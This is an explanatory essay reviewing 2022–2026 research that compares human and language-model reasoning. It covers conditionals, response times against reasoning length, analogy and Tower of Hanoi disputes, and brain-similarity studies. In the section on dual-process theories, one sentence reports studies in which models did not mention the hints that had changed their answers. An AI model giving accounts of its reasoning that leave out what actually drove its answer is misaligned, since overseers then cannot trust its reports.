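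In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) report a much larger comparison, in which 142 people and 46 models chose between two words to fill a gap in short everyday scenes. In one scene, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets warmer or colder. Both people and models did well on this. In another, the soup is on the table when Ali turns on the stove, so it is more likely to get colder, but both often got this wrong. Other scenes were about directions. If a painting is north of Ali and Ali turns round, the painting is still north of him. People got 58% of questions like this right, and 64% when the scene mentioned a distant city instead of a painting, though the geometry is the same.

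People were right 71% of the time. The model that resembled them most, Google's small gemma-4-12b, was right 61% of the time, and its performance rose and fell with people's across kinds of question (r = 0.89). Because this was the best match among 46 models, the correlation overstates how closely models in general resemble people, but there was also weaker agreement on individual questions across the whole set.

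Studdiford and Lupyan also checked that people had not been guessing. They gave a second group of 70 people some of the same questions twice, and accuracy on the first attempt correlated with accuracy on the second at 0.60, so people's errors are fairly stable. The 0.89 figure comes from averages over many people and many questions, in which individual quirks cancel out, so the fact that it is higher than 0.60 does not mean that a model predicts people better than they predict themselves.

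The more capable models' successes and failures matched people's less closely. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, both well above the human average. Careless mistakes about soup are therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't reason like a human, since people make them too, and the models that avoid them match people less closely.

Models do not share every human bias, however. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) tested judgments about an effect with two possible causes. For example, rain or a sprinkler could explain a wet lawn, and learning that the sprinkler was on should make rain less likely. People don't lower their estimate of the chance of rain enough. Most of the models did not show this bias and followed the stated causal rules more closely than people did. People seemed to allow for unmentioned causes, which may be sensible outside a laboratory.

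### What people hear in "if"

Ordinary listeners draw conclusions that logic does not license, and they are often right to. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared 25 models with 313 native speakers of Catalan, English, Italian or Spanish on scenes like these:

- Nobody has mowed the lawn. Mary had said that if Paul mowed it, he would get €50. Did Paul get €50?
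- John is not hungry. Mary says that if John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven. Is there pizza in the oven?

In strict logic, neither question has an answer, because "if p, then q" leaves open what happens when p is false. Yet people answered "no" to questions about the lawn more than 88% of the time, because they took Mary to mean that Paul would be paid only if he did the work. They answered "yes" to questions about the pizza 57% of the time, presumably because John's appetite has no effect on what is in the oven. The researchers scored both answers as correct.

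The models did as well as people when the first half of the "if" sentence was true, but when it was false, most followed one of two fixed patterns. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, kept to strict logic and seldom drew either of the human conclusions. Eight others read every "if" as "if and only if". One of these, Llama 3.3, gave the expected answer to 97.2% of questions like the lawn one, but to only 16.7% of questions like the pizza one. Models trained for reasoning did no better than the rest, and the choice of language made little difference. The researchers ran these tests in late 2025, and developers have since released stronger models.

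Morosi and colleagues conclude that the models handle literal meaning well but do not reason like humans, who fill in what a speaker leaves unsaid. Because people vary, this conclusion is better supported for some models than for others. Fewer than 12% of human answers about the lawn departed from the usual "no", so a model that keeps to strict logic there differs from nearly everyone. But 43% of human answers about the pizza were also "incorrect", and that average is consistent with two explanations. If those answers came mostly from people who never infer that there is pizza, Llama 3.3 reasons about "if" much as a large minority of people do. If each person sometimes draws the conclusion and sometimes doesn't, the model's rigid pattern is unlike any person's.

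A logic teacher would give GPT-5 full marks for refusing to say whether Paul was paid. Ana could praise the model's logic while Ben complains that it missed Mary's point, and the two need not disagree about anything.

### Taking longer over harder problems

Pylyshyn thought psychologists should look at how long people spend on problems as well as their answers. A reasoning model doesn't hesitate as people do, but it writes more text before some answers than others. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, tested whether the length of this text increases with human response times. They gave DeepSeek-R1 seven kinds of reasoning task that people had also done, and repeated the comparison with five other models.

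Within a single kind of task, the model tended to write more on problems that took people longer. The correlation was 0.43 for syllogisms and 0.27 for problems about relations between things. The model also tended to write the most on the kinds of task that took people longest. The McGovern Institute at MIT, where Evelina Fedorenko led the work, presents this as a similarity between models and people in the "cost of thinking".

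Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tested problems whose form gives no clue to their difficulty. With syllogisms, a model might have learned that certain forms are hard and write more whenever it is given one. Arthur's problems ask which of two events better explains how a short story got from its beginning to its end. In one, Alec works at a Renaissance fair, and later the performers have to make something seem part of the act. Alec's phone ringing during a performance explains this better than Alec jumping up in front of everyone.

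Arthur timed 120 people on 160 such problems, with each person doing 40. Longer problems take longer to read, so he removed the effect of length before comparing times with the number of tokens each model wrote. The correlation was 0.552 for GPT-OSS-120B, the closest match, and between 0.229 and 0.41 for six other reasoning models. It was 0.197 for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, and the difference between that and DeepSeek-R1's 0.327 could be due to chance.

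No model could predict human response times perfectly, because the times are noisy. Arthur measured this noise by dividing the participants into halves and comparing their average times, which gave a reliability of 0.861. The best model's correlation of 0.552 shows a real but partial match. It accounts for about 30% of the variation in the times, or about 35% of what any model could account for given the noise.

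People and models also tended to fail on the same stories. Human accuracy was 82.5% on the problems that DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8% on those it got wrong. Arthur takes this as evidence that the models had not memorised the answers. The overlap may also arise because some of the stories are ambiguous. On problems that at least three-quarters of the models failed, people did about as well as they would have by guessing, as one would expect if a story's two explanations were equally good.

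Arthur reports a correlation of 0.668 between the models' average accuracy and people's on each problem. Ana might cite this as proof that models make the same mistakes as people, while Ben might respond with the κ of 0.24 from the questions about documents. These figures come from different tasks. Ana's also compares averages over many people and several models, whereas Ben's compares one set of human answers with one system's. A model could predict which problems people generally find hard without reliably predicting which ones a particular person will get wrong.

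### What the match in effort means

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, objected that these correlations are not evidence of shared processes. They varied how much intermediate text GPT-OSS-120B wrote on six of de Varda and colleagues' tasks, from none to a great deal, and accuracy hardly changed on five of them. They also found that the model wrote about as much when adding two-digit numbers as when adding single digits, although people took longer over the two-digit sums. They suggested that developers train models on examples in which harder problems come with longer solutions, and that the models reproduce this pattern.

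The first result is less damaging than it looks, because a model that finds a task easy may lose little by writing less, just as a competent adult can take two seconds or ten over an easy sum and be right either way. In Arthur's tests, a higher effort setting improved accuracy on the hardest third of the problems. The result about addition is more difficult to explain away, because people found one group of sums harder and the model did not, but it rests on only twelve sums.

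Some of this dispute is about the word "alignment". Arthur replies that the match is an empirical pattern, not a claim about mechanism, and Vankov and colleagues do not deny that the pattern exists. Without the word, the two sides could still disagree about why the pattern exists. A model may write more because it has not yet found the answer, or because similar-looking problems came with long solutions in training. Researchers could test these explanations with problems that look hard but have an easy solution. The model should stop early once it finds the solution if the first explanation is right, and keep writing if the second is.

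Even if the model does respond to difficulty, this is only a general similarity to people, since many procedures take longer on harder problems. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, made a more specific comparison between successful and failed attempts at the same problem. All five reasoning models wrote more on problems that took people longer. But when a model got a problem wrong, it had usually written more than when it got that problem right, whereas people spent less time on the attempts that failed. The paper's title suggests that people who fail have often given up early, while models keep working when they cannot find the answer.

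Dual-process theories hold that effortful thinking can correct a hasty intuition, so if a longer chain of thought worked like human deliberation, it should also reduce bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested this prediction by repeatedly raising the limit on how much intermediate text models could write. The results count against treating the text as deliberation, as do earlier studies in which models did not mention the hints that had changed their answers.

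### A model trained on people's choices

Unlike the systems discussed so far, Centaur was trained to match people's results in experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe making it by further training a Llama language model on Psych-101, a large collection of people's choices in psychology experiments. Given a description of an experiment and what a participant has done so far, Centaur predicts what the participant will choose next.

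Centaur also helped to predict how long people took to respond, although the researchers did not time the model. They used Hick's law, under which response time rises linearly with the entropy, or uncertainty, of the response. If two options are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. If one has a probability of 90%, the entropy is about 0.47 bits, and the participant should respond sooner. Binz and colleagues calculated these entropies from Centaur's predictions and fitted them to nearly four million response times. The fit accounted for 87% of the variation in the times, compared with 75% for the original Llama model and 77% for psychologists' own models of the tasks. All three percentages include variation attributed to differences between groups in the data, such as individual participants, so the differences between the percentages are more informative than the percentages themselves.

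Centaur's success in predicting people's response times is therefore no evidence that it needs more effort when they do, because a formula predicted the times from the model's uncertainty about each choice. Good predictions of the choices themselves have the same limitation, since someone who has had lunch with a friend for years may know what she will order without liking any of it.

Jeffrey Bowers and other critics tested Centaur on a digit-span task, in which a person hears or reads a list of digits and repeats it. Vankov and colleagues report that Centaur repeated 256 digits perfectly. Most people manage about seven, and 256 is far outside the normal human range. The result shows that Centaur lacks a limit that human memory has. It is also a bad prediction, since a model of human behaviour should predict that a participant would fail.

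More generally, the critics argue that researchers have to change something and see whether the model and people respond the same way. A high correlation within familiar experiments can't replace this, because Centaur learned from the results of such experiments. But one failure on digit span doesn't show that every process in Centaur differs from its human counterpart, nor does it make the model useless to psychologists. If Centaur predicts some choices much better than a psychologist's theory does, the theory leaves out a regularity in what people do, and the psychologist can look for it without assuming that Centaur thinks as people do.

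### Exams written for people

Anyone who gives a model an exam designed for people relies on an assumption about its errors. Marina Mancoridis and colleagues make this argument in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), named after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly put up to impress Catherine the Great. It goes roughly as follows:

1. An exam contains only a few of the questions that someone who understands a subject could answer.
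2. A good result is evidence of understanding because people misunderstand a subject in a limited number of ways, and examiners choose questions that expose them.
3. A model might misunderstand the subject in a way that no person does, and these questions might not expose it.
4. So an exam designed for people is a valid test of a model only if the model misunderstands things as people do.

A pupil who can explain that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third, and the second with the fourth, can almost certainly pick out a verse that follows the scheme. A teacher therefore needs to ask only for the explanation. If a model could give the same explanation and still choose the wrong verse, the teacher would learn much less about the model by asking that question.

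The evidence is mixed on whether models misunderstand things the way people do. Small models and people make many of the same mistakes about soup and paintings, but Gemini 3 Pro and people fail on largely different questions about documents, and most models interpret "if" in ways that few people do consistently. An examiner who assumes that models and people misunderstand alike would have to check this for each subject and each model, and the answer could change with the next version.

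People who can state a rule do not always follow it either. Studdiford and Lupyan point out that people who know how to tell odd numbers from even ones often mistake 798 for an odd number. Some who get it right still say that 798 is "less even" than 400. When a model states a rule and then breaks it, a researcher should find out how often people do the same with that rule before concluding that the model's understanding is a sham.

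The word "only" in the conclusion is too strong. A model could misunderstand a subject in ways entirely unlike a person's, and the exam would still work if its questions happened to expose those misunderstandings too. An examiner also doesn't need a theory of how the model goes wrong if she tests enough of the subject. If she picks 300 of the 10,000 possible two-digit sums at random and the model gets them all right, she can be 95% confident that it would get fewer than 1% of the 10,000 wrong, whatever method it uses.

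But she has learned this only about two-digit sums. A teacher who sees a child carry correctly in a dozen such sums will expect the child to manage three-digit sums, because children who have learned to carry usually can. She cannot assume the same of the model until she knows that its errors follow the same pattern as children's, or has tested it on three-digit sums.

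## Two disputes over experiments on analogies and long puzzles

In two published disputes, researchers altered or enlarged problems that language models could solve, and the models did much worse. Critics replied that the new versions tested something other than reasoning. Both disputes involve a larger version of the problem facing the examiner who cannot infer performance on three-digit sums from performance on two-digit ones.

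### Letters in a new order

One dispute is about puzzles such as "If a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to?" Most people see that the last letter has changed to the next one in the alphabet, so they answer i j k m. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave such problems to 57 students and to GPT-3, a model from OpenAI. Some problems had a complication, such as a second string in reverse order or with every letter doubled. GPT-3's odds of answering correctly were 1.76 times as high as the students'. The kinds of problem that students found hard also tended to be hard for GPT-3 (r = 0.7). Webb and colleagues concluded that large language models can solve a broad range of analogy problems without any training on them.

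But the alphabet appears in its usual order all over a model's training text, so GPT-3 might have been continuing familiar sequences. Damian Hodel and Jevin West raised this kind of doubt in their *Response* (2023) and tried alphabets in a new order. One of them starts with x y l k w b f z t and later includes q a h v g m. The solver can see the whole alphabet, and the rule is the same as before. If q a h v changes to q a h g, then k w b f should change to k w b z, because g follows v and z follows f.

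*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) compared about 260 people with three OpenAI models on analogy problems that used the usual alphabet, reordered alphabets and made-up alphabets of symbols. On problems without a complication, people averaged 75% correct, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did much worse with the unfamiliar ones. Complications lowered scores for both people and models, and with one of them people got only 36% right and GPT-4 got 27%.

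Lewis and Mitchell also altered another of Webb's tests, a grid of numbers with one missing. In a simple case the rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 blank, and the answer is 6. The blank had always been in the bottom right corner. Lewis and Mitchell moved it in one version and replaced the digits with symbols in another:

| | Original grids | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
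| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Using symbols instead of digits made little difference to GPT-4's performance. This supports Webb and colleagues because it suggests that the model did not rely on familiar digits. The effect of moving the blank is harder for them to explain. GPT-4 could locate the blank, since it gave the right position in all nine cases when Lewis and Mitchell asked. Perhaps it did better with the blank at the end because the answer then continued the text.

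### Letting the model run code

Webb, Holyoak and Lu had by then answered Hodel and West, and an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell, in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They suggested that GPT-4 did badly on reordered alphabets because it had to work out each letter's position in a list, and language models are bad at counting. They therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs.

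In some of their problems, the last letter moved forward two places. When q a h v changed to q a h m, this version of GPT-4 wrote a few lines of code to look up the positions and found v at 15 and m at 17, counting from 0. It then moved the f in k w b f forward two places and correctly answered k w b t.

GPT-4 with code solved 40 of 60 problems with a one-place move and 30 of 60 with a two-place move. Webb and colleagues found no significant difference between these results and those of 196 people (P = 0.496), though a sample of 120 problems could miss a moderate difference. GPT-4 without code did clearly worse than people. The version with code did about as well on another alphabet the researchers had made up, so it probably had not memorised the answers.

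This is good evidence that GPT-4 could apply the rule to an unfamiliar alphabet when it had enough help, but weaker evidence that counting had been the obstacle. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only its answer, while the version with code wrote out its working at length. The written working may have helped as much as the programs did. Lewis and Mitchell also found that models could usually name the next letter in a reordered alphabet when asked for nothing else. Trouble with counting also does not obviously explain why moving a blank would matter.

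Part of this dispute is about what "GPT-4" refers to. Webb and colleagues described GPT-4 writing out its working and using a program to run code, while Lewis and Mitchell described GPT-4 answering immediately, so both can be right about the system they described.

The dispute over allowing code is about fair comparison. Webb and colleagues admit that people don't write programs to count the items in a list. They compare their test to research on young children, in which psychologists try to remove demands unrelated to the ability they are studying. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that GPT-4 can find the rule and apply it, but it would not support a claim that GPT-4 solves the whole problem as people do.

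If both sides stopped using the word "reasoning", they would still disagree about a matter of fact. Webb and colleagues expect models to fail on altered problems only when something such as counting interferes, whereas Lewis and Mitchell suspect that models depend more generally on problems resembling their training text. The results with the moved blank favour Lewis and Mitchell's view, but only for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answering immediately. Lewis and Mitchell did not test reasoning models.

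### Right answers from unintended rules

Mitchell's group later did test reasoning models, and looked at how they explained their correct answers. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used 480 puzzles from the ConceptARC collection. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles use simple concepts, such as inside and outside or top and bottom.

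The models received each grid as a table of numbers, with one number for each colour. OpenAI's o3, which could run code, solved 75.6% of the puzzles. People, who saw pictures, solved 73%. Beger and colleagues also asked for the rule in words. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or not the one the designers intended, compared with about 7% of people's.

In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row, and a participant said so. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the numbers that occur least often, putting them in order and taking the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and happened to give the right answer. But the numbers are arbitrary labels for colours, so recolouring the row could make Claude's rule pick a cell that isn't in the middle.

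The comparison with people is less certain than it looks from the two percentages. Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. If all of those were unintended or wrong, the human figure would rise to 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be smaller than 20 points. People also never saw the number codes, so they could not have used them. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people given tables of numbers might take similar shortcuts, and that nobody has tested this. They say they are challenging the assumption that a high score proves human-like abstraction, and their results do count against it.

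Webb and colleagues had treated the use of unintended rules as a sign that GPT-4 resembles people. In their experiment, 46% of GPT-4's errors followed a valid alternative rule, such as swapping the second and fourth letters when the intended rule was to sort them. In Lewis and Mitchell's earlier data, 39% of people's errors did. The two results are compatible because Webb and colleagues compared only wrong answers, while Beger and colleagues compared only right ones.

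When the puzzles were shown as pictures, the models were better at stating the rules than at solving the puzzles. Even with code, o3 solved only 29.2% of them, but it stated the intended rule for 40%. It often misread the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) have since made 1,600 new puzzles of this kind in *ConceptARC at Scale*, with ten test grids for each rule instead of three. With more grids, a model that relies on a coincidental pattern instead of the rule is more likely to get at least one wrong. Qwen3.5-27B, the best openly available model tested, got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

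This suggests that the models often had a rule that worked on some grids and not on others, but slips could also be responsible. Someone who knew the right rule but copied each grid correctly only 95% of the time would get all ten right on about 60% of puzzles (0.95¹⁰). Mondorf and colleagues chose open models so that others could repeat the work. The results may not hold for the strongest systems of 2026.

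### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence (an underlying ability) from performance (how someone does on a particular occasion). Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf stress in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) that competence and good performance can each occur without the other. Nerves can spoil a competent student's exam, and a student who cheats can do well without being competent. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons of humans with machines should respect this distinction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises his argument and adds that a model may assign suitable probabilities to the possible answers even when it is unable to answer in the required format.

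Format mattered in Beger and colleagues' experiment too. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 60.2% on the number tables without code, but 72.5% when the researchers also accepted correct grids with the wrong punctuation. This change in grading raised Claude's score without making it better at abstraction.

Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost entirely in one direction. Researchers often ask whether a model scored well without having the ability being tested, but seldom whether it scored badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf suspect a human-centred bias, which can lead people to dismiss an ability because a system exercises it in an unfamiliar way. Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses a related mistake, which Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", of comparing machines with an idealised human. For example, a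 critic might count each of a model's slips against its competence while excusing the same slips in people.

This objection is fair against anyone who thinks o3's score of 76% on ConceptARC shows that it cannot do such puzzles, since people scored 73%. It does not work well against Beger and colleagues, who also examined people's rules and reported that scores on pictures understate what the models can do.

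The distinction can also make a model too easy to defend, because its defenders can blame any failure on some obstacle. They should have to name the obstacle, and then someone should remove it and repeat the test. Webb and colleagues tried this by letting GPT-4 run code, although they changed other things at the same time.

### Four puzzles and a collapse

The other controversy began in June 2025 with a paper from Apple, whose researchers had earlier added the undersized kiwis to arithmetic problems. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules:

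- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never go on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to change sides by sliding into a gap or jumping over a checker of the other colour.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
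- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

The number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi grows very quickly. Before the largest disk can move to the third peg, all the smaller ones must be out of the way on the second. If moving N − 1 disks takes at least T(N − 1) moves, the solver needs that many to clear the largest disk, one to move it, and T(N − 1) again to put the others back on top:

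T(N) = 2T(N − 1) + 1

One disk takes 1 move, so two take 3, three take 7 and four take 15. Each number is one less than a power of two, and the formula preserves this pattern because 2(2ᴺ⁻¹ − 1) + 1 = 2ᴺ − 1. Ten disks need 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 moves, and fifteen need 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767.

Shojaee and colleagues checked each move with a program and accepted solutions that were longer than necessary. Ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both kinds fell to nearly zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, models began to struggle at seven or eight disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the tower with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs of people, which takes only 11.

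Two other results were more surprising. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models began to write less before answering, though they were well below their output limit. The models also failed at about the same size when the question included a complete procedure for solving the puzzle, both for the Tower of Hanoi and for Checker Jumping.

### Output limits, impossible crossings and tools

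*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that appeared in the same month, mainly objects that the Apple tests did not distinguish reasoning from the ability to print long answers, and that they included puzzles with no solution. Its human author credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

The first objection holds for towers of fifteen disks but not for towers of eight. Shojaee and colleagues allowed the models up to 64,000 tokens. With fifteen disks, that leaves fewer than two tokens per move, and the models had to write each move as a list of three numbers, so no model could have finished, however well it understood the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped towers of more than twelve disks. Twelve disks leave about 15 tokens per move, or half that if the model writes the full list once while thinking and again in its answer, as the instructions required.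 But eight disks take only 255 moves, which leaves about 250 tokens for each, and Shojaee and colleagues report that the first mistake came at around move 40. A model that stopped only to save space would have left its list unfinished, without making a wrong move.

The objection about unsolvable puzzles was correct but affected only part of the evidence. River Crossing with six or more pairs needs a boat that holds four, and the boat in the Apple test held three. Scoring a model as wrong on such a puzzle doesn't measure its ability, because the puzzle has no solution. Shojaee and colleagues have removed these cases and point out that the models were already failing with three pairs, which is solvable.

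Other critics suggested that the models failed because longer answers leave more opportunities for a random error. A model that makes each move correctly with a probability of 0.999 will complete 1,023 moves without a mistake only about 36% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues tested this explanation by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token. It then solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, though it had solved 18.2% of them when it chose tokens partly at random. Random choice is therefore unlikely to explain the failures, although a model that always chooses the most probable token can still have a small chance of error at each step. A constant error rate does not fit the results well either. One mistake in every 40 moves would spoil more than half of the five-disk solutions, but Claude nearly always got those right.

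Finally, critics asked why the models could not use tools. A short program can print the solution to a tower of any size, and the *Comment* recommends accepting solutions in other forms, to separate understanding a procedure from carrying it out. Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model could reproduce one without understanding the problem. They compare themselves to a teacher who makes students do integrals by hand.

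Their reply is reasonable if they want to know whether the network can carry out a long procedure itself. But if they want to know whether it understands the procedure, writing out hundreds of moves is a poor test, and they could instead invent a puzzle with no published solution and ask for a program that solves it. Webb and colleagues allowed code because they wanted to remove an obstacle, while the Apple researchers excluded it because they wanted to see what they could learn from the obstacle. Neither choice is unfair, but they support different conclusions.

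The models in the Apple study date from early 2025 or before, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the number of disks at which the older models failed is no guide to where a 2026 model would fail. The model that solved the unit distance problem must have kept a complicated argument in order, but that is a different task from listing hundreds of moves without a mistake.

### A person without paper

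Suppose Ana has to solve the ten-disk tower in her head and call out the moves. At one move per second, she would need 17 minutes, and fifteen disks would take more than nine hours. She would have to remember where every disk was the whole time, and she would almost certainly lose track. She would probably lose track with eight disks as well. People would give her physical disks to move rather than conclude that she could not reason.

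However, the models did have something like paper, because a model can read everything it has written and so could record the position of every disk after each move. The right comparison is with Ana when she has a pen and a long roll of paper but no disks. She could follow a simple procedure in which every other move takes the smallest disk one peg further round in the same direction, and each move in between is the only legal move of another disk. If she were patient, she could probably get through 255 moves, though many people would make a mistake or give up.

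This is a guess, because Shojaee and colleagues compared models with one another and not with people, so their results cannot show whether human performance would collapse in the same way. The drop in effort might even be humanlike, since the people in Wang's experiments also spent less time on failed attempts. The models' failure to benefit from a written procedure seems less human, but confirming this would require giving people the same test.

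If the two sides stop using the word "reasoning", they can agree that these models could not list the moves for a large tower, and that the largest towers and some of the crossings were unfair tests. Some of the remaining disagreement is about words. When a model knows a procedure but loses its place, one person may call that a failure of reasoning, while another calls it a failure of memory or typing. They may also apply different standards to people and machines, for example by giving Ana disks but refusing the model a program.

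They can still disagree about why the models went wrong at eight disks. The models may have had a general procedure but lost track of the disks. Or they may have been adapting solutions from their training text, which would also explain why they did so badly at River Crossing, a puzzle that Shojaee and colleagues think is rarer on the web. Researchers could test the first explanation by showing a model the current position after every move. If losing track was the problem, the model should make far fewer mistakes. They could test the second by starting the disks in an unusual but legal arrangement only a few moves from the end. A model that can work out moves from the positions of the disks should solve this easily, but one that relies on the familiar sequence should still go wrong.

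## What happens inside models compared with human brains

Showing a model the disks after every move would still test only its moves, but researchers can also compare what happens inside a model with what happens in people's brains while both work on the same items. They can read every number inside an open model. They mostly measure brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp, or functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels.

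### Comparing tables of differences

No voxel corresponds to a particular unit in a network, so researchers cannot compare the two recordings number by number. Representational similarity analysis, which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, compares relations between items instead. It has three steps:

1. Record how the brain and the model respond to the same items.
2. For each system separately, compute how much the responses to each pair of items differ.
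3. Correlate the two resulting tables.

Suppose the items are three sentences, and we have readings from two voxels and three units of a model:

| | Brain | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A: The dog chased the cat | 2, 1 | 0, 5, 5 |
| B: The cat chased the dog | 3, 1 | 1, 5, 6 |
| C: The nurse read the letter | 6, 5 | 4, 9, 8 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, we can add up the differences between the numbers. For A and B, the brain's readings differ by 1 in the first voxel and 0 in the second, which makes 1. The other pairs work the same way:

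| Pair | Brain | Model | Content words that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A and C | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| B and C | 7 | 9 | 3 |

The 0.997 correlation between the brain and the model does not show that they represent the sentences in the same way. The last column, which is based only on word counts, also correlates with the brain at 0.99, and word counts don't capture who chased whom. The correlations are high because the experimenter chose two sentences that share their words, A and B, and a third that does not, C.

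Real studies use more items and usually measure difference as one minus a correlation. They also have to allow for noise in the brain recordings. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) divides each score by a noise ceiling, the highest score the recordings' reliability permits. A raw score of 0.2 with a ceiling of 0.4 becomes 0.5. Like earlier studies, it tests every layer of a model and reports the best one, which makes a chance match more likely.

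The task alone can also produce a match between a model and the brain, because looking and pressing buttons engage brain regions for vision and movement in nearly everyone. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, without special training on brain data, produced patterns of activity across brain regions that correlated with people's at about 0.93. The paper concludes that such a correlation does not show that the model and the brain use the same process.

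### Removing the parts that look like a brain

*Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (2025) describes an experiment in which 25 people completed sequences of icons while researchers recorded their EEG and eye movements. In the pattern AAABAAA, for example, the next icon is B. Eight models did a version of the task in words, and only the largest were about as accurate as people. The researchers also found similarities between people's EEG and some layers of the models.

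Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, then asked whether the brain-like parts of a model are the ones that solve the puzzles. They studied attention heads, the components of a transformer that pick out earlier tokens and pass on information from them. They ranked the heads of 17 models in three ways:

- The brain score is the result of representational similarity analysis. It measures how well a head's table of differences between the eight patterns matches the table from people's EEG.
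- The patching score measures a head's effect on the answer. The researchers scramble the pattern in a prompt, insert the head's output from intact prompts, and see how much the probability of the right answer rises.
- The concept score measures how consistently a head's output reflects the pattern when the prompt changes, for instance from English words to German words or symbols.

They then used ablation, setting the output of more and more heads to zero, beginning with the highest-ranked. Removing enough heads of any kind will damage a model, so they compared each result with the effect of removing the same number at random. The table gives the largest extra loss of accuracy, averaged over the 17 models:

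| Ranking | Largest loss beyond random removal | Heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Patching score | 42.6 percentage points | 12.5% |
| Concept score | 20.7 percentage points | 19.5% |
| Brain score | 12.8 percentage points | 24.5% |

In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 125 heads with the highest patching scores, about 2.4% of the total, reduced accuracy from 71.5% to less than the 25% expected from guessing. Heads' brain scores and patching scores were almost uncorrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.017. The brain-like heads still contributed to accuracy, since removing them lowered it more than removing random heads did in 15 of the 17 models.

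Some attention heads focused mostly on the odd one out, such as the B in AAABAAA. In all 17 models, these heads' attention tended to match where people looked. But when Pinier and colleagues removed 800 of these heads from Llama-3.1-70B, the model still got 63.5% right, whereas removing 800 random heads usually left it below 50%. The match with people's gaze is also hard to interpret, because the odd one out is the correct answer in five of the eight patterns.

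The experiment by Pinier and colleagues does not show that AI and people solve problems differently, although the headline of ETV Bharat's *AI 'Brain' May Look Like Our Own* (2026) reported that they do. It identifies heads that the models need, but not the brain activity that people need. The EEG signal came from the 600 milliseconds after each glance at an icon, and Pinier and colleagues acknowledge that it can reflect looking, attention and difficulty as well as reasoning. If it mostly reflects looking, the brain-like heads resemble how people look at the puzzle, and the study did not compare how people and models solve it.

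The brain table also contains only 28 pairs, and a head may seem unimportant because other heads can perform the same function. Still, the results are strong evidence that a head's similarity to this brain signal doesn't show that the model relies on that head for the task.

Similarity to the brain may matter more for language in general. Merlin and Toneva (*When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, 2026) trained models to predict brain activity badly while still predicting text well, and the models became worse at other language tasks. This is compatible with the EEG result because retraining a whole network differs from removing attention heads during one kind of puzzle.

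### Sentences that swap their roles

The three-sentence example suggests that a better test would compare sentences that share their words but differ in meaning. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) did this in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, using 108 handwritten sentences that 30 people read in an fMRI scanner. One was "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director," and another was "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment."

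The study compared the brain data with eight transformers and 11 other models. Across all 5,778 sentence pairs, every main type of model correlated positively with activity in the brain's language network. The sentences in most pairs share few words, so even a model that ignores word order can tell them apart.

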